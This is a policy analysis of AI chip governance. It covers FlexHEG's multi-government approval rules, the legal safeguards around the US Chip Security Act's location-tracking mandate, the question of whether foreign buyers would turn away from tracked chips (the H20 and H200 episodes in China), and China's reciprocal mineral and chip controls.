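Region locks would raise a similar problem if the authority that ran the landmarks could shut down one company's chips by not replying to them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips accept landmarks from several states and send their requests anonymously. An authority then couldn't single out a company's chips, though it could refuse to answer all anonymous requests.

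### Rules that change only by agreement

A common set of rules is harder to turn against one owner than a licence, because the same rules apply to everyone. The manufacturer would install the rules and the list of approvers before selling the chip, and later changes would need joint approval. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design for FlexHEG, the approvers are major states or groups of states, and all must sign each change. Smaller states could share one signing key. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, which forces owners to install the next one.

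Unanimity protects each state from the others, but it also lets the state least worried about a danger decide whether anyone acts on it. If the approvers can't agree on a new version before the old one expires, all the chips lock, so one state could use the deadline to demand concessions. The threat would be worst from a state that had secretly broken the restrictions on its own chips, because they would keep working when everyone else's stopped.

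Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the existing rules, perhaps a majority or even one. If one approver were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Other governments could use attestation to check which version the chips were running, but the first government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this deception harder, but it would also make blackmail easier.

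Majority voting would prevent any one government from vetoing an update, but it would let a coalition target one country. If updates needed approval from three of five governments, for example, three could approve one that slowed a type of chip used mainly by a fourth. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes for this reason.

A permanent "baseline ruleset", which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would limit the damage from either system. A chip whose rules or licence had expired could still run in small clusters, or run particular models that the authorities had irrevocably approved as safe. For instance, a hospital could keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute between governments. But an irrevocable permission is dangerous if the model turns out to be harmful, and nobody could reliably fix a flaw in the baseline without the chip owners' cooperation.

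A permanent ban on certain future rules would give owners more protection. Researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG included such a ban. Chips would enforce agreed rules automatically, no authority would know where they were, and no update could make them report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could enforce such a ban. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect them in a proposed update, then put the check in firmware that nobody could correct later.

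Petrie and colleagues also concede that states could see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. A government that signs an ordinary treaty can still break it and accept the consequences, but one that had signed up to a ruleset couldn't change its own chips without the other approvers' consent. A state able to make chips could gradually leave by producing unrestricted ones, but a state that imported all its chips couldn't.

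Automatic rules might even make an agreement less stable, because if one side secretly breaks the restrictions on its chips, the other may need months to remove the restrictions on its own. Under a treaty that relies on verification, a side can respond to a violation immediately by dropping its own restraint. Petrie and colleagues conclude that FlexHEG would probably best protect its users' privacy if it only verified claims and didn't force updates.

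Under another proposed compromise, a company or state could lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so. Two rivals might take turns locking a few thousand chips at a time. Neither would give an outside body power to write new rules, and either could announce before the period ended that it would not renew.

### Building hardware that rivals can share

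Requiring several signatures is of little use if one country designed the chip that counts them. Open-source firmware lets each side look for hidden functions, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate weakness may be hard to recognise even in published work. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle flaws into two encryption standards. They propose joint design, in which engineers from each side must justify every choice to the other.

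If rivals can't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything leaving the AI chip would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If one side used a hidden function to extract data, the other's processor would expose the mismatch. But either side could deliberately cause a mismatch to stop the chip, so the arrangement protects secrets better than continuous service. Aarne and Petrie suggest duplicating the parts might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10%.

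Someone would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose inspectors from each bloc, random assignment of finished devices to customers, and detailed tests of about one device in a thousand. Tests at that rate would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one altered device if a saboteur had altered 1,000, and a 95% chance if the saboteur had altered 3,000. A saboteur targeting a single data centre might need to alter far fewer, but random assignment would make it hard for the saboteur to predict where those devices would go.

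### What exists only on paper

Shared signatures are established cryptography, and permissive action links show that governments will accept shared control of something dangerous. But nobody has built a working FlexHEG device, let alone one that needs several governments' approval. Baseline rulesets and limits on future updates are even further off, since their designers doubt that early versions could include them.

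Offline licensing isn't ready either. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggested in 2024 that a firmware version might take a year, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed licensing among the ideas that had no working prototype.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a $10 million to $100 million project to build a first version of FlexHEG. Its estimates for the separate parts total roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work, not including the work of combining them. If the parts fitted easily into existing equipment, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chip makers to include them in new products.

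An independent operator for location servers could be in place much sooner, because it requires a contract and a certification scheme but no new hardware. Nvidia's present system lacks even this separation, since the company supplies both the chips and the tracking service.

### Legal safeguards

The Commerce Department would have to issue its first rule within a year of enactment, long before any chip could divide control among governments. Until such chips exist, owners would have to rely mainly on the law for protection. Besides the statutory limits in their fifth guardrail, Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards such as public comment on draft rules, whistle-blower protection, internal inspectors general, a consumer advocate inside the regulator, judicial review and public reports.

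The June amendment requires "robust consultation with the public" on the rule. This can improve the rule before it takes effect, but it does little to help a company that later thinks officials have singled it out.

A warrant requirement would help limit misuse of the register. Congress could let BIS see the records of chips that had failed a check, but require a judge's approval before officials looked up a company's other chips or used the register for anything besides export enforcement. Officials who wanted to punish a cloud provider for hosting an opposition party would then have to give a judge a different reason for the search. The protection would be weaker for foreign owners, who would rely on an American judge to question American officials about national security.

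Courts and inspectors also need reliable logs. A signed licence proves that someone issued it, but it is much harder to prove that an authority did not secretly sign another. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would let an inspector notice a missing number. A refusal leaves no signature, so the law would have to require officials to answer by a deadline and give written reasons.

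Appeals are useful only if the chips are still running when the court decides. If a licence lasts 90 days and an appeal takes 180, an honest company could win its case three months after its data centre had stopped. Congress could require automatic renewal until the court ruled, but smugglers would then file appeals to gain six more months of use. Excluding chips that the owner could not produce for inspection from automatic renewal would remove much of that advantage.

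Expiry dates can restrain officials as well as chip owners. Just as a chip with an expiring licence stops working unless officials renew it, Commerce's record-keeping power could lapse unless Congress voted to renew it. A natural date would be about five years after enactment, when the assessments in the June amendment would finish. Officials would then have to show how many diverted chips the register had helped them find and how often they had used it for anything else.

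## Whether foreign buyers would turn away

American companies could lose foreign customers who expect a chip-tracking system to be abused, even if nobody ever abuses it. US trade associations raise this objection to the Chip Security Act, while the bill's supporters predict that verified chips would sell better. Nobody has yet sold chips under such a mandate, so the evidence has to come from comparable cases.

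### The industry's forecast

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned in its March 2026 statement that hurried legislation "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", but he gave no estimate of the sales at stake. DQI's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* reproduces the statement.

In DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies, argues that a tracking law would make the US government appear to be tightening its control over American AI products. Foreign governments that already doubt those products would doubt them more. Chinese companies would then advertise their chips as tracking-free, and buyers would have to choose between better American chips and Chinese ones they might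 trust more.

Flynn calls the allies' existing worries "unfounded", but the objection can still hold, because buyers can refuse a chip over a mistaken worry. Flynn also accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, and objects only to a government requirement. Flynn thought the March version's mention of workload verification, which the sponsors later dropped, would alarm buyers further.

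TechNet, another technology trade association, worries more about foreign regulators than about individual customers. A government that believed Washington could see into its data centres might require locally controlled hardware, even if no user data left the country. Companies there would have to comply even if they preferred American chips.

American chip companies have a lot of foreign business to lose. Oxman (2026), ITI's president, told a House subcommittee that their revenue was $318 billion in 2025 and that about three-quarters of their sales in 2023 were abroad. If that share still held, losing 5% of foreign sales would cost them about $12 billion a year. They reinvest about a fifth of their revenue in research, so they might spend $2.4 billion less on it. But these totals include chips for phones, cars and washing machines, which the Act doesn't cover.

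The associations represent companies that would have to pay for compliance, and they have made the same forecast about other bills. In September 2025, the semiconductor association SIA (2025) warned that the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, could send customers to foreign competitors. ITI (2025) wrote to congressional leaders the same month that there were "strong indications" that the Chip Security Act would make American chip companies less competitive, but named no buyer who had threatened to leave.

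Some people who don't sell chips share the concern. In a law journal note, Shao (2026) argues that the bill's ambiguous language could harm the US chip industry. CSIS compares the bill with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they feared American control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also influenced them, so it is hard to say how much the software mattered. The comparison is also imperfect because a country that rejects the F-35 can buy a capable European jet, but European chip companies have no equivalent of Nvidia's best products.

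### The supporters' forecast

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund thinks location checks would help keep foreign buyers, contrary to the industry's view. Without the checks, it argues, officials must either restrict exports to whole regions, which pushes honest buyers towards Chinese suppliers, or accept more smuggling.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of US policy proposals, supports the first part of this argument, warning that blanket bans encourage foreign companies to design American components out of their products. Buyers in restricted countries may be unable to get American chips unless the chips are tracked.

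Businesses that would profit from the mandate make the most optimistic forecast. The six tracking companies that wrote to Congress in June 2026 predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). The Action Fund doesn't sell tracking services, but it campaigns for the bill, so it too has reason to play down the costs.

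Faster approvals are the least certain of these benefits. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg article on how staff shortages, licensing bottlenecks and shifting policy at BIS could slow chip exports. If applications are delayed because BIS has too few staff to read them, a buyer's clean record won't shorten the wait. Failed location checks would also give the same officials more to investigate. The mandate could speed up licences only if BIS hired more people or let trusted buyers skip individual review, and the June amendment commits BIS to neither.

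### What happened to the H20

The best-known evidence for the industry's forecast comes from China. Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip with reduced performance, to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in mid-July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks".

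Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited US lawmakers' call for tracking and unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. The Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction in May, so no American law required these functions, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Xinhua (2025) adds that the regulator asked for supporting documents under China's network security, data security and personal information laws.

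Pressure on buyers had begun before the summons. On 15 July the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Within a week, according to Notebookcheck, China's cyberspace regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s on security grounds, and the industry ministry repeated the message. The country's main economic planning agency, which had long promoted domestic chips, then asked companies to stop buying any Nvidia chips, and several paused or reduced their orders.

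Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in August that Chinese officials' advice to avoid the chips was strongest for government and national security work. The advice was not an outright ban, according to the fuller version of the story in Advisor Perspectives (2025).

The dispute then moved to the H200, a much more powerful chip. President Trump agreed in late 2025 to allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications one by one, subject to security conditions. Washington approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held back most of the imports. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes the first deliveries, in August 2026, as a loosening of Beijing's block.

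By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter.

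### Distrust, industrial policy and US limits

Chinese companies appeared to want the chips. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Scarcity explains the increase, but customers would not have bid so much if they seriously feared that Washington could track or stop their chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

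The Chinese government's choices mostly fit a policy of protecting domestic chip makers. AsiaOne cites a July 2026 report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s to train models but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running the finished models. Training is the work in which Nvidia's chips are hardest to replace with Chinese ones. If officials had mainly feared tracking, they would have had little reason to treat the two uses differently, since a chip can be tracked equally well during either.

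However, fear of a kill switch could justify that distinction. A company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, but if someone stops the chips behind a payment service, its customers notice immediately. The stronger warnings about government work also look like ordinary security policy, because few defence ministries would willingly depend on a rival's hardware. Officials may have had both motives.

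US policy caused some of the lost sales. Washington banned the H20 for about three months, still bars the newer Blackwell chips, and imposed a 25% tariff on H200s that passed through the United States on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that new US export rules came out the day before Kress announced the halt. Comparing Nvidia's Chinese revenue before and after July 2025 therefore can't show how much distrust cost the company.

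China would probably have reduced its dependence on Nvidia anyway. Tang and Tran (2026) find in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that permission to sell the H200 did not appear to change China's drive to build its own AI technology, even though the chips helped Chinese companies in the short term. The H20 episode is good evidence that a government can use an American tracking bill to justify a policy it already favours, but weak evidence that customers with a free choice would avoid tracked chips.

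### Why suspicion alone can cost a sale

The H20 episode also shows that suspicion of a tracking function can cause trouble even if the function doesn't exist. Proving that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden feature is much harder than demonstrating a feature it does have, and most buyers couldn't check the evidence themselves. As Transformer observes, Nvidia treats worries about backdoors and tracking as the same problem, a lack of trust among overseas customers.

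Buyers have some grounds for suspicion. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. The trackers were separate devices for catching smugglers and didn't change the chips, but a buyer who learned of them might reasonably wonder whether the shipments contained other hidden devices.

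Even a small suspicion that a cluster will be shut down can matter to a buyer, because a shutdown would be so expensive. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million American cluster. It thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will shut the cluster down during its working life, which would cost the company $1 billion in lost business. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company would pay up to $110 million for an equally capable cluster without that risk.

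If the Chinese equivalent costs $150 million, the company will still buy American unless it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 5%. At $105 million, that threshold falls to 0.5%. American companies can therefore withstand a good deal of distrust while their products are far ahead, but much less once competitors catch up.

An informed buyer would worry less about a location check than about what officials might add to it later. An explicit ban on kill switches would address that fear more directly than another statement from Nvidia. Publishing the software and allowing inspections by the buyer's own experts would also help, since the buyer would no longer have to take the seller's word.

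### What buyers elsewhere have done

The objection mainly concerns customers outside China, because US rules already limit Chinese purchases. The Gulf is the clearest test. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. At the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier, each allocation would be worth about $1 billion.

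G42 had already given up Chinese equipment to get American chips. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing the equipment out because it couldn't work with both sides. Both Gulf companies are backed by governments with close ties to Washington, and both wanted the most powerful chips available. A hospital or a small cloud company might be less willing to accept the same terms, or less able to meet them.

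Malaysia has accepted some controls on American chips and shown some interest in Chinese ones. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the remarks. In July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. The rule covers chips leaving the country and doesn't let Washington monitor Malaysian data centres, but it shows that a government will accept inconvenience to protect its supply.

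Malaysia did not have an entirely free choice. Earlier in May, the US Commerce Department had warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. A country that keeps buying from Nvidia after such a warning may prefer Nvidia's chips or may fear the penalty for buying Huawei's, which makes it harder to tell how buyers would respond to tracking if they could switch without consequences.

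European buyers distrust American technology more openly. Flynn says that some countries want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and that traditional allies have told American vendors they need not apply for contracts. The International Criminal Court, for example, is leaving Microsoft Office. Yet Europeans who want independence from American cloud companies often buy American chips to achieve it. In November 2025, Deutsche Telekom announced that it would build a €1 billion AI data centre in Munich with up to 10,000 Nvidia chips, and presented it as a way to keep German industry's data under German control.

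Distrust of American cloud providers can therefore increase sales of American chips. A tracking mandate might weaken that effect, because it would bring American oversight into the data centres where Europeans had hoped to avoid it. Deutsche Telekom would probably have to accept audits or pings unless it gave an American company control of the data centre, which would defeat the purpose of avoiding American providers.

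### The forecasts after Snowden

American technology companies have faced a similar loss of trust before. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Two months later Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. He assumed they would lose about 10% of the foreign market to competitors for the lower figure and 20% for the higher one. An analyst at the research company Forrester thought the losses for the wider industry could reach $180 billion.

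American cloud companies kept growing. Revenue at Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. But growth alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because revenue might have grown faster without the scandal. If Amazon Web Services had lost a fifth of its potential sales in 2016, its revenue without that loss would have been about $15.3 billion, and its accounts would not show the missing $3.1 billion.

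Market share is a better test, since Castro expected foreign rivals to take the business. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, found that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Customers who wanted to avoid American companies had local alternatives throughout this period, but most of the growth went to American companies. These figures start four years after the disclosures, so they don't rule out an earlier dip, but they make a large, lasting loss of customers very unlikely.

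Some American companies did lose government contracts. Germany's interior ministry announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the telecoms company Verizon, citing the surveillance revelations. In China, Reuters found that the network equipment maker Cisco had 60 products on a central government purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. China was also trying to build up its own suppliers at the time, so the cause is ambiguous, as it is with the H20.

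Surveys overstated how many customers would leave. In the summer of 2013 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked people outside the United States how the disclosures had affected them. Some 56% said they were less likely to use an American provider, but only 10% said they had cancelled a project with one. People can express reluctance in a survey without having to pay for an alternative, find staff to run it or explain the delay to their managers.

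The comparison with chips is imperfect. American cloud companies responded to the scandal by encrypting more data and building more data centres in Europe to try to regain customers' trust. A chip maker bound by a mandate would have less freedom to adapt. But the agency had secretly obtained the contents of private communications, whereas the Chip Security Act would publicly require a check on a chip's location. If customers mostly tolerated the agency's surveillance, many would probably tolerate a location check.

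CSIS cites a less reassuring precedent, the Clipper chip. It says that European and Asian companies advertised alternatives on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and that American companies lost business. It gives no figure for the losses, and unlike buyers of advanced AI chips, buyers of encryption could easily find substitutes.

### What else buyers could choose

For now, the main alternative to Nvidia's chips comes from AMD, another American company that the mandate would cover. China has the strongest reason to sell untracked alternatives, and Huawei has looked for customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, according to Oxman. But AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that Chinese chips did not yet match the capabilities of the H200, which was already behind Nvidia's newest products.

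China also has trouble supplying its own companies with AI chips. According to CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, Huawei could produce about 200,000 AI chips a year in 2025, while Chinese demand for the H20 alone was about 1.8 million. Even if Huawei had since tripled its output, it could have met only a third of that demand. The figures are old and come from a campaign for the bill, but the tripled server prices and the very large RTX Pro order show that the shortage had not ended by late 2026.

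China could export some chips for political reasons even while demand at home was unmet. Beijing might decide that winning a government customer in Southeast Asia was worth more than supplying another Chinese data centre. Chinese chips could also attract some buyers without outperforming Nvidia's. A ministry that wants to run a finished model for its own staff needs much less performance than a company training a leading model, and may care more about privacy.

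Chinese companies are expanding too. The 2025 ITI letter cites a report that China planned to triple its AI chip production in 2026, so the competitiveness objection becomes stronger with time. A buyer who rejected tracking in 2027 would struggle to find enough good chips elsewhere, but might find them more easily by the end of 2030, when the first enhanced security measures could become compulsory. CSIS expects European and Israeli chip makers to present themselves as neutral as well, though they would first need chips that could do the same work.

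The June amendment's waiver might come too late to help. By the time the Secretary could justify using it, some customers might have rewritten their software for Chinese chips, and they would have little reason to pay for rewriting it again.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

Better evidence would come from actual purchases. Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for overseas neoclouds from 30 November 2026, too recently to have produced results. Researchers could eventually compare these companies' orders with those of American neoclouds, which the rule doesn't cover. Growth differs between countries for many other reasons, so the comparison would need several quarters of data from before and after the change.

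The experiment would test tracking by a company, but Flynn objects to tracking by a government. The other records in the table would help separate the two.

| Evidence | What the industry's forecast implies | What the supporters' forecast implies |
|---|---|---|
| Public tenders outside China | More tenders exclude chips that a foreign government can require to report | Tenders accept location checks, perhaps with limits on the data |
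| Records of lost sales | Buyers choose Chinese chips of similar price and performance because of tracking | Buyers leave mainly because of price, delivery times or licence delays |
| Orders from overseas neoclouds | Orders fall behind those of comparable companies without compulsory tracking | Orders keep pace |
| Export licences | Monitored buyers wait as long as others | Monitored buyers get faster approval or larger shipments |

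Tender conditions are the easiest of these to collect, because many governments publish them. They would also show which kind of monitoring buyers reject. A tender that forbids remote disablement but allows audits would be a reason to rewrite the kill-switch clause, but not to abandon location checks. Chip companies already have records of lost sales, and their warnings would be more persuasive if they showed those records to Congress in confidence.

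A buyer survey could add to this if it avoided the mistake of 2013. It could ask purchasing managers to choose between specific offers, rather than ask whether tracking makes a chip less attractive. For example, they might choose between a tracked Nvidia cluster available in three months and an untracked Huawei cluster that does the same work but costs 40% more and arrives in a year. By varying the price, the delay and the type of monitoring, researchers could estimate how large a discount would make up for a given delay or type of monitoring. The Commerce Department could commission such a survey while it prepares its first report to Congress.

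## Reciprocal controls by other states

Foreign governments, as well as buyers, can respond to a chip-tracking mandate. They can impose their own controls, some of which would hurt American companies that don't sell chips. Critics call this danger reciprocity, a term that covers three different responses.

### Copying, access demands and retaliation

A state that copied the mandate would put the same monitoring into its own exports. China could order Huawei to add a location check to every AI chip it sold abroad, with the replies going to a Chinese server. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur with both Nvidia and Huawei chips would then report to two rival governments. But copying would do little harm to the United States, which buys almost no Chinese AI chips, and it would stop Huawei from advertising its products as free of tracking. China would gain more by tracking cars or solar equipment, which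 it exports in far larger numbers.

A state could instead demand access to American chips on its own soil. To run its own landmark, it would need only the chips' public keys. Demanding Nvidia's firmware signing key would be far more dangerous, because that key works on chips anywhere. Once Nvidia had agreed to one such demand, it would struggle to refuse the next, and thieves would have another copy of the key to steal.

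A host government could also forbid the reporting. China's Data Security Law already bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The owner of an H200 sold lawfully in China might therefore break Chinese law by responding to a location check from an American landmark server, and break American rules by ignoring it.

A government that can't match the United States in chips can retaliate by restricting something else that American industry needs, such as the rare-earth metals used in electric motor magnets. This harms carmakers that can't buy the magnets. China has mostly restricted minerals and kept foreign chips out, whereas warnings about reciprocity usually describe other states copying American controls. None of the measures described below involves putting trackers in Chinese chips.

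### Beijing's case

Chinese officials have objected mainly to losing access to chips, and much less to tracking. In July 2026, when senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that supply chains result from market forces and business choices. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, urged the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, but did not mention location checks (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

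China sharpened its complaint on 17 November, a day after the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule also requires export licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The department cited a high risk that smugglers would divert chips to China through those countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called this "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was policing trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

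The charge of long-arm jurisdiction applies to tracking as well. A seller normally has no say over a product after selling it, but under the Chip Security Act an American rule would still apply when the chip passed to a new owner in Malaysia, and to any later owner. Washington replies that the buyer accepted the conditions when it bought the chip. This is a better answer to the buyer's complaint than to China's, because China never agreed to the conditions.

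*Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, from China's international state broadcaster CGTN, questions whether customers truly own a product that a foreign government can track. It also warns that hackers could take over the trackers, and treats the Clipper chip and the surveillance that Snowden revealed as part of one pattern.

CGTN is wrong to say that the bill provides for a remote kill switch. The question about ownership is harder to dismiss, because American critics of the bill ask it too and a foreign owner has less chance than an American one of changing the rules.

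### What China has done

China's strongest retaliation has involved minerals. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring case-by-case export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in the magnets of electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

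In October 2025 China went further by applying its controls to goods made in other countries. Certain foreign products would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company exporting $50,000 worth of magnets would have had to apply to Beijing if they contained $50 worth of Chinese rare earths. Officials would also have reviewed exports for making advanced chips case by case. Global Rift notes that the United States has long used this kind of extraterritorial control on semiconductors. Beijing had previously objected to such long-arm jurisdiction.

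Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's mineral controls had helped it win the American suspension, though the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and farm goods.

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls ran out, China extended it by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as part of a wider pause in trade measures while China and the United States negotiate a lasting deal. On 24 November, a week after its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United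 States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in place.

| Chinese measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 ban on exports to the United States | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
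| April 2025 licensing | Seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 expansion | Five more rare earths, related technology, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| November 2025 order | Foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres | Known from press reports |
| January 2026 customs instruction | Entry of Nvidia H200 chips | Eased for some deliveries in August; most chips still waiting in November |
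| October 2026 draft catalogue | Exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI | A draft when published on 16 October |

China has also restricted foreign chips at home. Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions* relays a Reuters report that officials told state-funded projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips and cancel plans to buy more. According to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers*, most large data centres in China have had some government money, so the order could cover most new ones.

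In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents to block H200s, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary, as Dataconomy's *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions* (2026) reports. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 each, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). As with the H20, Beijing may have been protecting Chinese chip makers as much as responding to Washington.

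The October 2026 draft would extend China's export controls to its own AI technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve national defence and of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with stacked components. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. Like American policy, the draft treats AI as a strategic export, but it would restrict who receives the technology without monitoring them afterwards.

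These measures give the reciprocity objection a firm basis, but other states adopted them in response to US chip policy as a whole, so nobody can say how much of that response a location check would have provoked without other limits on chip sales.

### Would Washington accept the same treatment?

One way to test a government's position is to swap the countries and see whether it still holds. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would also run the chip mandate, decided a similar case when it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles (cars that communicate with outside networks).

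As issued, the rule covers passenger vehicles and bans certain connectivity and automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. The ban extends to connectivity hardware in the 2030 model year. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

The Bureau's two main reasons were that a hostile government could collect data about drivers and their surroundings, and that it could gain remote access to the cars and manipulate them. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had asked Americans in 2024 to imagine someone in Beijing disabling huge numbers of cars on American roads at once. The Bureau acted before any such attack because Chinese companies had the technical means and Chinese law could compel them to help.

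A foreign government could reason the same way about American chips. Nvidia can update their firmware, and US sanctions can force it to stop serving a customer. If the mere possibility of remote control justifies banning Chinese cars, Washington cannot easily call foreign worries about American chips irrational. Some opponents and supporters of the mandate do call them irrational.

The comparison is imperfect. A car carries people, so a record of its movements reveals much more about private life than the rough position of a server. A hacker who controls a car could also kill someone, while a ping can't steer or stop anything. Foreign companies can challenge an American order in independent courts, whereas Chinese courts are not independent in security cases. But this gives foreign owners only limited protection, since American judges usually defer to the government on national security.

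The United States could defend both policies consistently by accepting that every country may reject technology that a rival can access remotely. China's exclusion of American chips from sensitive sites would then be as legitimate as the American ban on Chinese car software. The two governments already behave this way. In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing objected, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A year earlier, Beijing had given its state-funded data centres a similar order about American chips.

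The comparison therefore shows that the United States would refuse the terms it wants others to accept, unless it could inspect the technology and be sure it contained no switch. A chip mandate could still be justified.

### Why both sides impose controls

A simple game shows how two governments can both impose controls and end up worse off. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain themselves or impose controls on the other. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

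| | China restrains itself | China imposes controls |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States imposes controls** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by imposing controls and 3 by holding back too. If China imposes controls, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by imposing controls whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries impose controls and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

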